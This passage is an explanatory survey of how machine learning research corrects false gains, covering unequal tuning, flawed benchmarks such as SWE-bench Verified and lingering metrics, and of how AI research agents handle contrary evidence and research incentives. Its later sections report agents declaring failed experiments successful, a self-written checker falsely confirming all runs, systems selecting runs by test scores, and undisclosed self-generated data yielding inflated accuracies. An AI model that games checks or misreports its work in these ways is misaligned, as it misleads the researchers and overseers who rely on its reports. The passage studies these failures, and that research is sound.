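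Something close to this happened in language modelling. By 2016 the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time, seemed to have fallen behind two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, which came from an automated search. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned all three with the same automatic tool. The table shows their results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. The scores are perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

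| Design | Best earlier published score | Score after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The highway network went from leading the LSTM by 3.6 points to trailing it by 3.9. When Melis and his co-authors retrained their best models from different random starting points, the scores varied so little that they considered a gap of 1 point reliable. They could not rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM, but they thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned their design heavily, which is hard to avoid while developing something new. On a third dataset, the larger versions of the three designs scored nearly the same.

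*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached the same conclusion, with a score of 57.3 for a plain LSTM. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) introduced a new variant and tuned it the same way as the plain version. Melis co-wrote it, though, so it is weak evidence about whether other people changed their habits. By then most language researchers were leaving LSTMs for the transformer, a 2017 design that processes all the words of a passage in parallel.

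### Image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a model that makes images with a second model trained to tell them from real ones. The first GAN paper appeared in 2014, and many variants followed. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven of them on four image collections. They tried 100 random settings for each variant on each collection, used nearly the same network throughout, and reran the best setting 50 times. The experiments would have taken almost seven years on a single graphics processor.

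Lucic and colleagues found that most GAN variants reached similar scores with enough tuning, and that a worse variant could beat a better one if it was tuned much more. They found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the commonly used version of the original GAN.

Their own table does show that some newer variants helped, though only on certain kinds of image. The Wasserstein GAN, from 2017, was level with the original GAN on handwritten digits and had a better average score on the other three image collections. On celebrity faces it scored 41 against the original's 55, where lower is better. A refinement of it reached 30 on faces but did much worse than the original GAN on digits.

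Several of the same researchers then ran a second comparison, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018), and made its code and trained models public. Four years later, *StudioGAN* (2022) still reported practices that made comparisons unfair, and offered a shared software library that could build 30 existing GANs. By then, image researchers were moving to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.

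### Baselines that papers copied from one another

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search with one photograph of a bird finds others of the same species. Papers from the late 2010s often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested 13 loss functions, the formulas a network is trained to minimise. They tuned each one automatically for 50 rounds on data kept apart from the test images, then did ten final runs.

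The improvement since 2006 nearly disappeared. On bird photographs, the nearest match was correct 68.1% of the time with the contrastive loss from 2006, a higher rate than with any newer loss. The best newer losses beat it by about 4 percentage points on cars and 3 on shop products.

Much of the apparent progress came from poor scores for the old methods. Musgrave and his co-authors traced some of these scores to a 2016 paper that used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. It also set the margin, which controls how far apart the triplet loss pushes dissimilar images, to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. In an example of literature anchoring, most later papers cited the low scores without running the old losses themselves, although anyone with a graphics processor could have checked them.

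Other advantages were harder to see. One widely cited 2017 paper started from a stronger network than its competitors had used. A 2019 paper did not mention that its code froze part of the network during training, which added 2 points according to comments in the code. Most papers also chose their settings based on test scores.

Musgrave released his code and a library of loss functions, so later authors had less excuse for copying a baseline. At least two other teams criticised the subfield's comparisons around the same time. Nobody appears to have counted how many later papers have tuned the old losses properly.

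### Two rounds of transformer changes

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, but the best-known language models use few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) built more than 40 of these changes into the same codebase and tested them on question answering, summarisation, translation and general language understanding. Most made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped usually were small, added parameters or computation, or had originally been developed in that codebase.

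This study kept the settings fixed for almost every variant instead of tuning each one equally. Narang and colleagues argued that a useful change should work without special settings. But the settings had been chosen for the unmodified model, so the test probably favoured it. As a check, they tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, and reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the unmodified model's 2.18. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and the six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

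Developers did adopt some of the changes that had passed. Meta's Llama models, for example, use SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, two small modifications that had improved quality. RMS normalisation had also improved speed.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and models with 1.2 billion parameters. After correction for the number of comparisons, two changes improved the average score on 12 tests and five lowered it. All three attempts to train a 3-billion-parameter model with one of the two improvements then failed. The other improvement, Softpick, raised the average from 48.3% to 49.2%.

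Even Softpick's gain is doubtful. The correction assumes that three runs of the baseline show exactly how much results vary between runs. A second test, which allows for there being only three runs of each model, gave a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying that by the 19 comparisons gives about 0.10, which would not pass. However, Zhao and colleagues did not tune each change individually, so some of the changes that failed might do better with their own settings.

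### What goes quickly

Records in machine learning rarely last long. Four papers from 2016 reported Penn Treebank perplexities of 73.2, 69.0, 65.4 and 62.4, and in 2017 the two studies of well-tuned LSTMs brought the figure below 59.

Practical advice can also change fast when following it wastes a lot of money. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published rules for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. With ten times the computing power, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and used about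 as much computing power to train. Within a year, Meta was training its first Llama models on far more text than Kaplan's rules recommended.

Researchers took longer to work out why Kaplan's team had gone wrong. Hoffmann blamed the way the team had lowered the learning rate during training. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the original result and traced the error to three other causes, including a warm-up phase that was too long for small models. By then, developers had followed Hoffmann's better advice for two years without knowing what had caused the error.

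### Metrics and explanations last longer

Researchers have been much slower to give up their metrics. BLEU, introduced in 2002, scores a machine translation by how many short sequences of words it shares with a human one, so it penalises a good translation that uses different words. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed in 2006 that a higher BLEU score did not guarantee a better translation. Yet when Benjamin Marie and colleagues examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020, nearly 99% reported BLEU and about three quarters relied on it alone, even though more than a hundred alternatives had appeared in that decade. A researcher who switches metrics on her own can no longer compare her results with older papers, and referees will probably still ask her for the BLEU score.

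Training loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text, has a similar weakness. Narang and colleagues found that it tracked scores on a set of language-understanding tests closely, with a correlation of 0.87. But sigmoid attention, one of the changes Zhao and colleagues tested, lowered average accuracy on their tests by 16 points while worsening the loss by only 2.4%, which would have seemed nearly harmless on its own.

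Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer, have also stayed in use despite strong criticism. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned. Maps from some methods changed, as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method from 2014, hardly changed, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned. In 2021 Nishanth Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods that radiology researchers were using, and all eight failed at least one of the study's criteria.

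An explanation can survive because no practical work depends on it. Batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that rescales the signals inside a network, makes training faster and more stable. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping each layer's inputs from shifting as earlier layers changed. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise that made those inputs shift more than in an ordinary network. The noisy network still trained about as well, so the original explanation was probably wrong. Engineers went on using the technique, much as physicists kept Carnot's result after dropping the fluid theory of heat.

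Explaining a gain that never existed is worse, because there is nothing to explain. Musgrave and his co-authors point out that many metric learning papers gave theoretical reasons for their claimed improvements.

A wrong formula can also stay in use. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe one from a 2020 OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback. The formula is meant to give the distance between a model's normal output and its output when people generate several answers and keep the best. Mathematicians later showed that it gives only an upper limit on that distance. Several influential studies had already used it as an exact value, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has checked whether those studies' results change.

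### Optimisers and reinforcement learning in 2025

Unequal tuning was still producing false gains eight years after Melis's study. An optimiser adjusts a model's weights during training, and most language model developers have long used one called AdamW. Inventors of rival optimisers have claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW does. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues thoroughly tuned ten optimisers and compared them at four model sizes. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

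Some corrections never reach a journal or conference. Schaeffer and colleagues report that a researcher found that the claims for one new optimiser relied on a badly tuned baseline, and announced this on Twitter. He never wrote it up because he thought other researchers would not value the paper.

Similar problems emerged in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Nikhil Chandak and colleagues found that several papers reporting large gains in mathematical reasoning had understated the models' scores before training. Under standard test conditions, those scores were higher and the gains were smaller. Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues found that many of the reported gains could have been due to chance. One popular test had only 30 questions, so a single lucky answer raised a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

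Rulin Shao and colleagues trained one model in the Qwen family with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Many academic researchers had tested their methods only on Qwen models, so some may have credited a new method with an improvement that almost any training would have produced. These results don't show that reinforcement learning fails at AI companies, which use far more computing power and a wider range of tasks.

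### Two coding benchmarks

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a more reliable version of an existing set of programming problems. Its 500 problems come from real software projects, and AI companies soon reported their scores on it whenever they released a major model. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 23 February, advised everyone to stop reporting these scores.

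OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any errors in the problems it did not audit. A model that wrote correct code every time but failed those 82 problems would score about 84%. Lermen cites a score of more than 85%, so that model passed some of the faulty tests, either by chance or because it had seen the solutions in training. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems before.

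OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its problems were broken. The two error rates are hard to compare because the 16% is a minimum, but they suggest that many developers moved from one faulty benchmark to another.

The faults in SWE-bench Verified had been there for 18 months. OpenAI went looking for them when progress slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in half a year, and OpenAI wondered whether the models or the problems were to blame. Companies had less reason to question the benchmark while scores were climbing quickly. OpenAI deserves credit for discrediting a benchmark it had helped to create, though by then the benchmark did little to distinguish the leading models. Epoch AI's results page for *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

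### A place to publish refutations

Most machine learning research appears at conferences, which have no editors who can correct or withdraw a paper afterwards. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conferences should therefore have a separate track for "Refutations and Critiques". Referees would judge submissions by standards designed for criticism, the original authors could respond, and the conference would link each critique to the paper it challenges.

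Strong critiques can already get into the main conferences. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues won an award for showing that many deep reinforcement learning algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some of those claims were six years old by then. They also say that reviewers are often indifferent to critiques and occasionally have ties to the work being criticized.

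Their evidence is mostly anecdotal, as they admit, and several of the anecdotes come from disputes they took part in. Refutations can also be wrong. The critics of one defence against manipulated images later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, published the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues as a position paper in 2025 but has not created the proposed track. The closest equivalent is an experiment at its 2026 meeting, where the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which predates the proposal, becomes an official track, according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. Papers in this track must first be accepted by a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and do not appear in the conference proceedings.

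The new track is also narrower than the proposal. It covers whether published results can be reproduced and whether they generalise, while Schaeffer and colleagues also wanted critiques of results that reproduce but do not support the conclusions drawn from them. It accepts only studies of papers published since 2025, so a challenge to an older claim, such as the first explanation of batch normalisation, would have to be submitted elsewhere.

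### Refuted or replaced?

No one seems to have tracked citations to machine learning papers before and after a refutation, as several teams have done in psychology. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a critique of a well-known paper on manipulated images has 2% as many citations as the paper itself. They also cite Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers, which has nearly 14,000 citations although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. These counts include critical citations as well as favourable ones, and many people who cite Doc2Vec may have found that it works well enough for their purposes.

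The re-tests suggest that researchers abandon a method mainly because a better one arrives. Melis and his co-authors had found that the LSTM held up against its newer rivals, but the transformer soon displaced all of them. Diffusion models largely displaced GANs too, both the good variants and the bad. Hoffmann's correction spread quickly partly because it came with a better model. Lakatos made a similar argument about why scientists abandoned Newton's theory of gravity.

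A method needs more than novelty to replace an established one, since AdamW has kept its place despite years of challengers. But when a field drops a bad method because a newer one has replaced it, rather than because someone refuted it, the field may not learn what was wrong with the evidence for the old method. Language researchers had a clear demonstration of unequal tuning in 2017, yet teams still had to expose the same mistake in metric learning in 2020 and in optimisers in 2025.

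In metric learning, false gains lasted about four years even though fair comparisons were possible all along. This counts against the view that weak tests cause most of the delay. The selection view explains it better, because a paper with a new record was easier to publish than one showing that an old method still worked. Cost may also have mattered, since Melis's tuner needed about 1,500 trials for a single LSTM, which few university laboratories could have afforded in 2017.

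AI research agents could take over the work of tuning, since searching through settings is tedious, easy to score and needs no laboratory. But researchers would still have an incentive to tune one method harder than the other. Suppose that agents let the inventor in the first example try 10,000 settings for her own method and 100 for the old one. The best of 10,000 draws lies about 3.85 standard deviations above the average, so she can expect to report 77.7 against 75.0, which is still a false gain of 2.7 points.

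## Whether AI researchers change their minds when evidence goes against them

If careers were the main reason scientists hold on to bad ideas, AI agents should readily give up refuted hypotheses. In 2026, several teams studied how agents respond to contrary evidence, mostly by giving them research problems and reading what the agents wrote while working.

### How often agents revised a hypothesis

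In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on problems from eight scientific domains. Four domains mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating molten silica or operating an atomic force microscope. Three required it to work out something hidden: the ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule from its spectra, or the layout of a resistor network. Planning a chemical synthesis fell in between.

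The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two scaffolds. A scaffold is the program that passes a model's requests to its tools and returns the results. In one, ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning before each action.

The analysis of reasoning covers only 626 transcripts, all from ReAct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each transcript as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer. It then drew arrows between related steps, such as from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. Ríos-García and his co-authors searched the resulting graphs for predefined patterns. A hypothesis with no arrow leading to a test was an untested claim. They counted it as refutation-driven revision when contrary evidence led to a new hypothesis.

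In 68% of transcripts, the agent ignored evidence it had gathered, and in 53% it made a claim that it never tested. It revised no hypothesis in 71% of transcripts, and revised one because of contrary evidence in 26%. Only 7% contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was a particular isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted that structure anyway, reasoning that simulations can have errors. This excuse led to no new prediction, unlike Le Verrier's proposals of unseen planets.

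The table gives the share of each model's transcripts that contained a pattern.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence gathered but never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Claim never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| No hypothesis revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |

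### What the percentages count

The 68% probably overstates how often the agents ignored evidence. It is the share of transcripts in which an agent did so, rather than the share of evidence ignored, and one unused result seems to be enough for a transcript to count. The labelling rules also treated every message from a tool as evidence, which would include a confirmation that a file had been saved. An agent that uses its tools more often therefore has more chances to ignore something. This may be why Claude, which performed best and made the most tool calls, has the worst figure in the first row. It would also explain why the rate was higher for procedural problems (82%) than for problems with a hidden answer (60%).

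The 71% includes agents that never found contrary evidence. An agent whose first hypothesis was correct had no reason to revise it. Unresolved contradictions are closer to what people usually mean by stubbornness, and they appear in at most a quarter of any model's transcripts. Claude revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence more often than it left a contradiction unresolved, though some transcripts may contain both.

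Some of the numbers are also uncertain. The appendix puts refutation-driven revision at 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, far below the figures in the table, and does not explain the difference. One of the three models under study also labelled the transcripts. Experts agreed with 95.7% of its labels in a sample of 25 transcripts, but they seem to have been checking existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than labelling from scratch.

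A transcript may not show how the model reached its answer, either, because a model can use a result without mentioning it or write a justification for a conclusion it reached in some other way. The study appears to have no human comparison group. Chemists thinking aloud over the same spectra would also leave some evidence unused, and without knowing how much, nobody can say whether agents are more stubborn than people.

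### Continuing from somebody else's mistake

A separate experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues avoids most of these problems because it measures success instead of interpreting transcripts. They chose tasks that agents solved 20% to 80% of the time and started new attempts with steps from an earlier attempt already in the agent's history, as if the agent had taken those steps itself.

When agents inherited all but the last one or two steps of a failed attempt, their success rate fell to 12% or less on identifying ions and molecules but stayed at 40% or more on building a machine learning model to predict material properties. Inheriting the first steps of a successful attempt helped little on the ion and molecule problems, where agents improved only when they were given nearly the whole solution.

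Ríos-García and his co-authors conclude that an agent becomes anchored to wrong reasoning. The ion problems have another possible explanation, because the experiment actually repeated the inherited steps, which used up part of a limited sample. Spectra don't run out in this way, so anchoring is the more likely explanation in the problems that use them. If anchoring is the cause, an operator who suspects that an agent has gone wrong should start a new one, which costs far less than replacing a scientist.

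### Newer models on longer projects

GPT-4o was released in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so both were well behind the leading models by autumn 2026. The evidence on newer models comes from longer projects, where a model has to revise a research plan, not just a guess about a molecule.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

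The two agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and carrying on. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

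The agents kept a weak research design despite strong criticism, but they had earlier abandoned ideas on weak evidence. Within those ten hours both had given up their most ambitious targets, and they rejected hypotheses after testing them on small datasets that they had assembled by hand or generated artificially. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

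*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested the newest models of any of these benchmarks. Nine agents, including ones running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were asked to carry out 15 follow-up studies that scientists had proposed for their own papers. None of the 135 resulting papers met all of the scientists' conditions. The team read the records of 64 attempts to find out why. In 58, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work, and in 34 it did not backtrack enough.

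Lenient checks can keep contrary evidence from reaching an AI agent. Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against the same schedule. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

Lee and colleagues use "insufficient backtracking" for an agent that sees it has missed an objective and writes up the shortfall instead of trying something else. The term may suggest clinging to a refuted hypothesis, but an agent can accept the evidence and still fit the description. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged that its new method did worse than the existing one on all three materials it had held back for testing, then wrote the paper around that result. Many scientists would call this an honest negative finding, but it failed the benchmark because the scientist had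 asked for a method that worked.

GPT-6 Astra followed the benchmark's integrity rules in 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol in six, Claude Opus 5.5 in four, and the other six agents in none. This suggests that some newer models keep their claims closer to their evidence, although GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. The audit's totals combine all nine agents, so they don't show whether the newest ones are better at changing their minds.

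*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to automate a research project with older models. Three of the attempts failed. The agents regularly reported success when an experiment had plainly failed, and one went on testing its hypothesis although the baseline scored 95% below its established level. Trehan and Chopra proposed that training that rewards models for pleasing people may be one cause, but they did not test this explanation.

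### Making agents write down what they believe

An AI agent may lose track of its hypotheses if they are scattered through thousands of lines of text. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which is designed to prevent this. When an agent proposes a hypothesis, it must state the probability that the hypothesis is true. After a test, the agent attaches the result as evidence and states a new probability with its reasons. It can declare a hypothesis supported only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it must shelve the hypothesis and explain why.

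The protocol was tested on questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favours, and why. Without it, an agent running on GPT-5.5 used 83% of its steps for tests and none for explicit belief updates. With it, the agent usually updated its beliefs after new evidence. The setup partly explains this difference, since only the agent using the protocol had a form to fill in. But some of the recorded changes were large. The agent's confidence in one textbook-style explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and its confidence in the replacement fell from 0.58 to 0.18.

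No hypothesis that started with a confidence above 0.7 was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi accept that the agent may have been this confident only when confidence was justified, or may have judged the hypotheses it favoured too leniently. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for being counted as supported.

The protocol also leaves the size of each update to the agent. By Bayes' rule, a failed test with 80% power should lower a belief from 90% to about 65%, but the protocol would allow a drop to only 89%. The agent must also certify a computed result as trustworthy before the result can change a belief, so it could protect a hypothesis by declining to certify results that count against it. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest giving this job to a separate auditing agent. They did not test whether an agent using the protocol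 reached more accurate conclusions than the ordinary agent.

A stricter method did improve accuracy. In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent maintained several rival causal models of the system it was studying. It chose experiments on which the models disagreed, and recorded each model's prediction before running them. It then revised the models that had predicted wrongly, and discarded any revision that fitted the new result but contradicted earlier results.

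In simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, GPT-5.5 found the right law on 56% of first attempts with this system and 7% without it. It also ran about a quarter fewer experiments with the system. The success rates are consistent with 31 and 4 successes out of 55 attempts per condition, probably 11 worlds tried five times each. Other methods, which improved the agent's prompts or stored lessons from earlier attempts, reached 11% at most.

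This result weakens the conclusion of Ríos-García and colleagues that better scaffolds alone cannot repair agents' reasoning. They found that scaffolds accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, against 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability, but they compared only two simple scaffolds. But the team that built EvoSCM ran the comparison itself, and tuning one system more than another has often produced false gains in machine learning. EvoSCM also changes several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from recording predictions in advance.

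### A claim that refuted itself

Other agents can also challenge a claim. Lei and Lei (2026), in *How a Prediction Dies*, describe this happening on AITRAP, an online platform where AI agents add to a shared tree of ideas in six problem areas and can stake value on claims about it. On 19 October, one agent registered a claim that most links between problem areas would keep coming from a single line of ideas, as five of the first nine had. Other agents objected three times that the claim was too vague to judge. The claimant eventually specified that the claim would fail if, once there were at least 20 links, fewer than half came from that line.

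This rule required a trial run on the nine original links, and the trial exposed a programming error that would have made the count zero out of 79. The first count under the rule, on 25 October, found nine out of 79. The claimant posted a refutation and gave up its stake.

This was quick, but it is closer to keeping a promise than to changing one's mind, since under the rule the claimant had nothing left to decide. It is also unclear how much of the work an agent did, because Lei and Lei describe the faulty program as their own. The claim was six days old and little depended on it. The case suggests that critics can help most before the result arrives, by making a claim specific enough for the result to refute.

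### From one task to a whole field

An agent that drops a guess about one molecule still takes the rest of chemistry for granted. In the largest study, agents began each task with no memory of earlier ones, so anomalies could not accumulate across tasks as they do in a field. Hardly any of these tests gave models evidence that contradicted what they had learned as established fact. The simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws come closest, but GPT-5.5's 7% success rate there may only reflect how hard the problems were.

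AI agents may have a deeper attachment to what they learned in training. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents kept returning to outdated software commands, even when their instructions pointed to current ones. The agents had probably learned the old commands in training, so restarting them would not have helped. A field's shared assumptions would also appear in the training data, far more often than a software command.

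AI agents that fail to revise their beliefs during a task could still slow a whole field down. If they run most of the field's experiments and pass over odd results, contrary evidence will take longer to appear. Agents that revise well may not be enough to correct a field, because a thousand of them can each correct their own guesses without questioning a premise they all share. A field can also progress despite stubborn individuals, as geology and chemistry did, provided that somebody else checks their work.

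AI agents have no careers, but they sometimes hold on to hypotheses that their own evidence contradicts, so careers cannot be the only cause of this behaviour. It is unknown whether agents do this less than scientists. None of these teams has trained a model to revise its beliefs and measured the effect. Ríos-García and his co-authors recommend rewarding good reasoning during training, but a model rewarded for transcripts that contain revisions might learn to fake them. Keeping records at least lets other people see when an agent has ignored a result. Also requiring the agent to commit to predictions in advance seems to improve its conclusions, but only a comparison between agents that differ in this one requirement would show by how much.

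## Whether AI researchers would acquire career and prestige incentives

An AI agent without a career could still behave as if it had one when the people or programs that train it, copy it or give it computing time favour something other than correct results. This can happen in at least five ways, none of which requires the agent to care about its own future.

| Source of the incentive | Human counterpart | Does the agent have to care about itself? |
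|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards positive or polished papers | A student learning what referees like | No |
| Operators keeping the models, agents and runs that score best | Laboratories copying the methods of successful rivals | No |
| Reputation that decides who gets computing time | Grants that follow past success | No, though caring would make it worse |
| Deference to famous names, learned from human text | Referees who trust an eminent author | No |
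| The interests of the people and firms running the agents | A laboratory head who needs publications | No, because the people care |

An agent that valued its standing would be harder to correct. A better grader should fix the problem if an agent exaggerates because its grader rewards exaggeration, but an agent that valued its reputation might be careful in front of the better grader and exaggerate everywhere else. The behaviour researchers have documented so far can be explained without assuming that agents value their reputations.

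### Training on reviewers' approval

If developers reward a language model for research papers that score well, it learns to write whatever the grader rates highly. A grader that reads only the finished paper often can't tell a sound result from an exaggerated one.

Some developers already train AI researchers to earn good reviews. CycleResearcher (2025) trained one model to write papers and rewarded it with scores from another model that reviewed them. In simulated reviews, its papers averaged 5.36, between human preprints (5.24) and accepted papers (5.69). These scores measure how well the model learned to score with an automated reviewer, but they are little evidence that its findings were true. Citations would be an equally poor reward, because researchers cite findings that hold up no more often than findings that fail.

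Trehan and Chopra suspected that training on people's approval had made their agents too ready to declare success. Researchers could test this directly by training two otherwise identical agents, one with a grader that reads papers and one with a grader that reruns the experiments, and comparing what the agents report.

Developers can also teach competitive behaviour on purpose. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, observes that agents working alone never show how researchers "race for priority, credit, attention, and resources". The models' developers therefore built a simulated research community, giving each agent a name, a temperament and a scientific specialty. They set the agents to work on a shared pool of open problems and saved everything they did as data. A model trained on these records might learn to cooperate better, to protect its claims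 to priority, or both.

### Keeping the run that looks best

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, laboratories became less careful over thousands of generations because the most productive ones spread. Selection can work much faster inside an automated project, since a system may run dozens of experiments in a day and keep one.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which run to keep. Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose between methods using a validation set and save a separate test set for a single final score. If they choose by test score instead, they are partly selecting for luck.

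Luo and colleagues invented a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to decide whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. From each of 20 research projects they took five candidate runs whose order from best to worst was the same on training, validation and test scores. Then they reversed the test scores, giving the best candidate the lowest score and the worst the highest. Each system chose a candidate 200 times with the true scores and 200 times with the reversed ones.

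| System and test scores | Chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores | Chose the candidate with the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, true | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, true | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

A system that did not use the test scores would have chosen the same way in both conditions. Both systems did use them, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. The mundane cause is that the step that picks a run had access to the test scores.

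NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* makes a stronger claim, based on a talk by Shah, that the agents ran an experiment several times, reported only the best outcome and hid the rest. Luo and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim. They fed altered scores to one step of each system, and in Agent Laboratory that step chooses which run to build on. The reversed scores also created an odd situation, since a careful researcher who sees a method do well in validation and badly on the test should look for a bug before choosing anything.

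According to NDTV, Shah also said that the agents fabricated results. The closest match in the paper is that both systems sometimes used only part of the supplied data or generated their own. The AI Scientist v2 did this in five of 20 runs and Agent Laboratory in two, and the papers they wrote did not always disclose it. In four of its five, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies above 97%, although Luo and colleagues had mislabelled enough of the data to cap an honest score at 70% or 80%.

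Other results look less like careerism. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four benchmarks on the list, however hard they were, and neither system seemed to pick metrics that made its own results look better. But The AI Scientist v2 chose easy benchmarks more often when it could see the best existing score on each one. In that case, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not see the scores.

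Someone reading only the final paper would struggle to notice any of this. An AI auditor given just the papers identified such faults correctly 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, although it wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects.

Developers also select between whole systems. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, used an automated reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist, and took rising review scores as evidence that newer models write better papers. On conference papers from 2025, the automated reviewer was about as accurate overall as human reviewers, but it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers in an earlier study accepted 17%. Developers who kept the highest-scoring version would be selecting for papers that satisfy a lenient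 reviewer.

Agents can also influence who replaces them. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, a system in which every agent must eventually leave but can write its successor's role. The successor may also inherit the agent's name and private notes. This is meant to preserve different research styles, and it may do so. It also resembles a professor handing a research programme to a favourite student, and it removes the fresh start that replacing an agent would otherwise provide.

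### What newer agents report

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 used models that are now old. Kirgis and colleagues ran their agents on Claude Opus 4.8, then read the raw logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. They were surprised that the agents had started with more marketable claims and then dropped them in favour of negative results.

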